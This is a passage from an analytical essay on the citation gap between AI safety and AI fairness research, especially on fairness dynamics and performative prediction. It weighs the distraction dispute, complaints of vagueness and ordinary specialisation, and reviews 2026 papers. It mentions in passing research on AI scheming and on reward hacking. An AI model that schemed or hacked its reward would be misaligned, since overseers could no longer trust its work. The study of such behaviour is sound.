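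These experiments measured people's reactions immediately after they read a few headlines, so they do not show how years of debate affect grants, hiring or researchers' choice of topics. Researchers might also avoid each other's work because they believe the distraction argument, even if it is wrong.

The timing suggests this belief did not cause the gap around fairness dynamics. If it had, contact should have declined once the dispute intensified after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But most of the known contact came later, including the forecasting papers of 2023 and Chan and colleagues' paper at FAccT, and some of the most notable omissions date from 2020.

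The best-known participants in the dispute also did not write any of the six fairness dynamics landmarks. They include Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, whom Swoboda and colleagues name as critics of the focus on existential risk.

### The complaint that ethics research is too vague

Roytburg and Miller pair the distraction argument with a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may matter morally but don't specify what to change in a model. A safety researcher who had tried and failed to turn such recommendations into code might stop reading ethics papers.

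This complaint could help explain why safety researchers neglect critical theory or work on participatory design, in which affected people help plan a system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found participatory methods almost completely absent from safety papers. But the complaint can't explain the neglect of research on fairness dynamics, which is as mathematical as the static fairness research that Critch and Krueger did cite.

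### Attempts at reconciliation

Several researchers tried to settle the dispute before it became prominent. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described "presentist" and "futurist" factions and proposed that they unite around their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

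Critch and Krueger cited that article in their 2020 safety agenda but cited no landmark work on fairness dynamics. The article is only two pages long and makes a general case for cooperation. Such a case can improve relations between two fields, but readers can still finish it without learning which papers to look up.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone acknowledged that researchers have different priorities but argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe those differences badly. Fairness dynamics is a good example. A credit-scoring system sounds near-term because it is an ordinary present-day technology, but its effects on a group's access to loans may build up over decades. A safety researcher who sorted papers by these labels could misclassify research on delayed impact as near-term.

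*Bridging the gap* suggests that the two sides seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for agreement on what to do without agreement on why. Both sides could support independent audits of AI systems, for instance, even if one is looking for discrimination and the other for dangerous capabilities. This might work well for policy but would help research less, because the reasons for a result determine where else it applies.

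Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the fields deal with their differences: open confrontation, refusal to engage, coexistence without much contact, and work on shared problems. Coexistence best describes fairness dynamics and AI safety at NeurIPS and ICML. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it can lead one group to rediscover another's ideas without citing them. They recommend starting from shared problems instead of trying to reconcile the fields' values, and most of the successful contact over forecasting and recommender systems began that way.

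### Ordinary specialisation

Researchers have limited time and mostly read papers close to their own work. If this is the main cause of the citation gap, similar gaps should exist between groups that have no quarrel, and even within a single field.

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) describe a gap within fairness research. They told the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness that its members and related communities had studied bias and discrimination extensively but had given little attention to the ethics of performative prediction. Machine learning researchers had by then used the term for five years and produced enough technical work on it to fill Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey. A quarrel with AI safety cannot explain why fairness researchers neglected an ethical question raised by work so close to their own.

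Khosrowi and colleagues' complaint concerns ethical questions, such as who is responsible when a prediction steers people towards an outcome, so it suggests a gap between the mathematicians who study performative prediction and the ethicists who might assess it. Citations are also missing between technical papers. For example, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss feedback loops without citing Pagan and colleagues' classification of them.

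Interpretability research is a similar case on the safety side. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They say the newcomers seldom engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The two groups use similar tools on similar models and have no obvious disagreement about present and future harms.

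This case shows that safety researchers can miss closely related technical work without any political motive. It doesn't separate specialisation from the institutional explanation, because the complaint is partly about where people publish. Transformer also describes a paper that warns researchers on AI scheming against repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes 50 years ago. Those scientists worked in a much more distant field, so safety researchers would have been even less likely to know their work.

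Specialisation also explains why publishing at the same conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, did so little to connect the two communities. Roytburg and Miller's collection includes 15,407 papers from NeurIPS and 7,979 from ICML. If 100 of these were about fairness dynamics, a safety researcher who read 200 of the papers at random would have a 42% chance of seeing none of the 100. Researchers choose papers by topic, so the real chance of missing them all is probably higher.

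Specialisation could explain almost any missing citation, which weakens it as an explanation here, and it is hard to test without citation figures for other pairs of specialities. For instance, if fairness dynamics papers cited control theory far more often than AI safety, despite a similar overlap in subject, specialisation alone would not explain the gap.

### Which explanations fit fairness dynamics

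The disputes over distraction and vagueness explain the wider divide between AI ethics and AI safety much better than they explain this gap. They concern public attention, regulation and the value of social criticism, which are central to many ethics papers but marginal to a proof about retraining. They may still have had an indirect effect, since a safety researcher who associates the word "fairness" with a hostile debate may not open a paper with that word in its title. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and it would not explain why safety researchers missed papers on performative prediction, whose titles seldom mention fairness.

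The communities study different subjects, which matters mainly because it leads them to use different terms. Safety researchers also often publish on forums, which makes their work harder for fairness researchers to find. Both effects are stronger in a small field, because fewer people work on both sides and can point out a missing reference, as Alexander Pan did in the forecasting case.

### Signs of change in 2026

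Some safety campaigners have moved towards present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that present economic concerns could win public support for action on existential risk. However, Hashim wrote in *AI populism's safety problem* that the foundations of a coalition concerned with both kinds of risk looked shaky.

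These changes concern political strategy more than research. A campaigner can warn about job losses without reading models of how hiring algorithms affect a labour market. Academic meetings also still partly separate the subjects. Roytburg and Miller point out that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the fields together, tends to put safety and ethics into separate tracks in its call for papers.

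Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that safety abstracts increasingly resemble ethics abstracts is a better sign of convergence, although AI writing tools may account for some of it. Reference lists give more specific evidence. Eight papers from 2026 deal with problems that the two fields share:

| Paper | Subject | Cites related work from the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Heitzig | self-fulfilling forecasts | yes |
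| *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* | honest forecasts | yes |
| *When Predictions Shape Reality* | performative prediction | yes |
| Tice and colleagues | training text about misbehaving AI | no |
| Wang and Huang | reward hacking | no |
| Góis and colleagues | strategic classification | no |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | repeated lending | no |
| De Pasquale and colleagues | recommender systems | no |

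All three papers that cite the other field are about forecasts that affect their own outcomes. The gap seems to be narrowing in both directions on that subject. *When Predictions Shape Reality* also cites Khosrowi and colleagues, so the ethical discussion they called for has begun to reach the technical literature.

The other five papers show little change. Eight hand-picked papers can't establish a trend, but the pattern is what we would expect from specialisation if contact spreads one problem at a time. The dispute over priorities would not explain it, since a researcher who objected to the other field on principle would have no reason to make an exception for forecasting. Even a shared problem does not always lead to contact, because Tice and colleagues also study a self-fulfilling prediction and their paper is among the five.
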